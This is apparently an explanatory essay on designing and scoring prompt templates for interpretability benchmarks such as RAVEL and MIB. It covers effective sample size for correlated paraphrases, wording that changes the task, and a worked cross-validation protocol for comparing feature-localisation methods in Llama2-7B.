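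Changing a template that includes a worked example usually changes both the frame and the example. Suppose a feature works after "Toronto is in Canada. {E} is in" but fails in a JSON entry that follows an example about Rome. The cause could be the frame or the example. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* describes a similar problem in experiments that show every participant the stimuli in the same order, where order effects look like stimulus effects. Researchers can measure the effects of frame and example separately by combining every frame with every example, which takes 25 prompts for five frames and five example cities.

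Subject matter could range from travel writing to legal records. In the adversarial tests of the Mary and John circuit, prompts about kisses and necklaces often gave the worst results, which suggests that even a small change of topic can matter.

Changing the language is the most demanding test and the hardest to score. If a French template asks for Tokyo's continent, the right answer is "Asie", so the researcher has to translate the expected outputs as well as the prompts. A feature should pass if it represents the continent in a form common to both languages, but fail if it mainly promotes the English word "Asia", even though it worked in every English template.

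### Why fifty paraphrases may count as two

Two of Huang and colleagues' sample templates for an object's colour state the colours of two things and then leave the model to fill in the colour of {E}. Both begin with a red apple and differ only in the second example, which is a purple violet in one and blue turquoise in the other. They count as two templates, but a feature that works in one will very probably work in the other.

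The loss can be put in numbers. Suppose the templates come in families of m similar wordings, and ρ is the correlation between the scores of two templates in the same family. Then T templates are worth about

T_eff = T / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If 50 paraphrases all belong to one family and ρ is 0.5, they are worth 50/25.5, or about two. If ρ is 0.8, they are worth 1.2. Five families of ten with the same ρ of 0.8 are worth about six. The values of ρ are invented, but whatever the value, extra paraphrases of one sentence can never be worth more than 1/ρ templates.

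A researcher with only one family would not notice the problem, because the 50 scores would lie close together, s_T would look tiny, and the interval would be narrow. The same concern applies to the Mary and John task in MIB, where each test set has about eleven templates that all share one sentence structure. Eleven may be a reasonable sample for a claim about that kind of sentence, but they may count as only one template for a claim about how the model identifies the receiver of a gift in English.

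*Understanding Evaluation Illusion in Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) tests models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using templates grouped by how similar they are. Templates in one set differ only in single words or characters. Those in another keep the meaning but vary vocabulary and style. A third set keeps the instructions and output format and varies only the phrase that asks for step-by-step reasoning, from no such phrase to elaborate guidance. A localisation benchmark could group its templates in the same way. If scores vary as much within the near-identical set as across the stylistic one, the feature is sensitive to trivial details and ρ is low. If scores hardly vary within the near-identical set, adding more near-copies would waste computing time.

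### When a new wording changes the task

A language model can easily produce hundreds of templates by paraphrasing, but some will have slightly different meanings. RAVEL's templates for language include "People in {E} usually speak" and "The official language of {E} is". For Lagos, "Yoruba" is a reasonable completion of the first and "English" of the second. If a swap makes the model say "Yoruba" where the label is "English", the feature appears to have failed, though the model may have completed the prompt correctly.

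The form of the expected answer can also vary between templates. One of RAVEL's sample templates for timezone ends "Time zone in {E} is", after an example whose answer is "America/Santiago". Another is a JSON entry that already contains "UTC", so the answer is only the number of hours. Tokyo and Seoul have different timezone names but the same UTC offset, so swapping their timezones should change the answer only for the first template. One sample template for an object's category is a YES or NO question about whether the object is an animal, while another offers a choice of "plant", "animal" and "non-living thing". Swapping a rock's category into an oak tree should leave the first answer at NO but change the second from "plant" to "non-living thing".

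Adding an instruction to reason step by step changes the model's behaviour more. The answer no longer comes straight after the prompt, and the model may first write the city's name again, which creates a new vector for the name that the intervention did not modify.

Before using a generated template, a researcher should therefore run the unmodified model on it and compare the answers with those from the original wording, entity by entity. Overall accuracy could hide a template that works for most cities but means something different for the rest. Reading a random sample by hand would catch most of the remaining problems. The researcher should also record how many templates these checks remove, since removing every wording on which the model behaves differently would leave templates that vary in wording but not in how the model responds to them.

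### What an average over varied templates hides

The more kinds of template a dataset contains, the more likely it is that the model handles some of them with a different mechanism, and a circuit found on the whole mixture may combine several mechanisms. A mean score of 0.70 could come from ten templates that all score 0.70, or from seven that score 1 and three that score 0. In the second case, the method has found something real that applies to only seven of the templates, and the scores for individual templates show which seven.

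Every benchmark already computes those scores to get the average, so they require no extra computation. Publishing them would also give other researchers the values of s_T and s_d they need to plan their own tests.

Benchmarks should report the lowest template score alongside the mean, but adding templates tends to lower that score and make every method look more fragile. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.10 across templates and nothing else varies, the worst of four templates will be about 0.10 below the mean on average, and the worst of 22 about 0.19 below. Lowest scores are therefore comparable only when methods are tested on the same templates, with the same number of pairs for each template. The worst template should also be rerun with new entities, because part of its low score is probably due to chance.

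### A worked protocol

Suppose a researcher wants to test whether method A is better than method B at finding the feature for a city's country in Llama2-7B, using the 800 cities that the model answers questions about correctly.

1. The researcher chooses the kinds of variation before writing any templates. Combining plain text or JSON, worked examples or none, and a question before or after the city gives eight families. Six templates in each make 48. The cities in the worked examples come at random from a separate list. If a template fails the checks on the unmodified model, another from the same family replaces it.
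2. Of the 800 cities, 400 go to training, 200 to development and 200 to testing, for base and source inputs alike.
3. The researcher leaves out one whole family, trains both methods on the training cities in six of the others, and uses the seventh with the development cities to choose the layer and feature size. The test uses the test cities in the family left out, so that both the cities and the kind of wording are new.
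4. After eight rounds, every template has served as a test template once. Rotating the families in this way gives 48 test scores per method, whereas a single test quarter would give 12.
5. In a separate set of six rounds, the researcher holds out one template from every family instead. If scores are much higher here, the method copes with new wordings of a familiar kind but not with a new kind.

About 200 Cause pairs per template are enough. At a mean score of 0.5, sampling 200 pairs adds 0.00125 to the variance of a template's score, compared with 0.01 from a standard deviation of 0.10 between templates. The researcher tests Iso the same way, with prompts about the other attributes.

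Training for all 14 rounds takes only about four hours per method, based on the speed that Huang and colleagues report for a 128-dimensional DAS feature (about 17 minutes for 20,000 pairs). Scoring takes 20 seconds per 1,000 pairs. Trying all 32 layers and four feature sizes in every round would multiply the training time by up to 128, so the researcher would need to narrow the options in a pilot that uses other templates.

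The table shows invented Cause scores from the rounds that leave out a family, averaged over its six templates.

| Format | Worked examples | Question | A | B | Lead of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | No | After the city | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| Plain | No | Before the city | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| Plain | Yes | After the city | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| Plain | Yes | Before the city | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.03 |
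| JSON | No | After the city | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| JSON | Yes | After the city | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| JSON | No | Before the city | 0.48 | 0.49 | −0.01 |
| JSON | Yes | Before the city | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Mean | | | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.03 |

Templates in the same family are alike, so the interval should be computed from the eight family means, not from the 48 templates or the thousands of pairs. A's leads in the eight families have a standard deviation of 0.025, which gives a standard error of 0.009. With eight values the multiplier is 2.36, so the 95 percent interval for A's mean lead runs from about 0.01 to 0.05. The interval for A's own mean is much wider, from about 0.58 to 0.76.

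These intervals are approximate because the researcher picked the eight families instead of drawing them at random, and because features from different rounds share most of their training data. Resampling whole families and cities together many thousands of times would also account for the choice of cities, but it would not solve either problem.

On these figures, A is probably better on average for prompts of these kinds, but it has no advantage on JSON prompts that put the question before the city, where both methods succeed only about half the time. The researcher should look for separate features on those two families before claiming that either method has found where the model stores a city's country.
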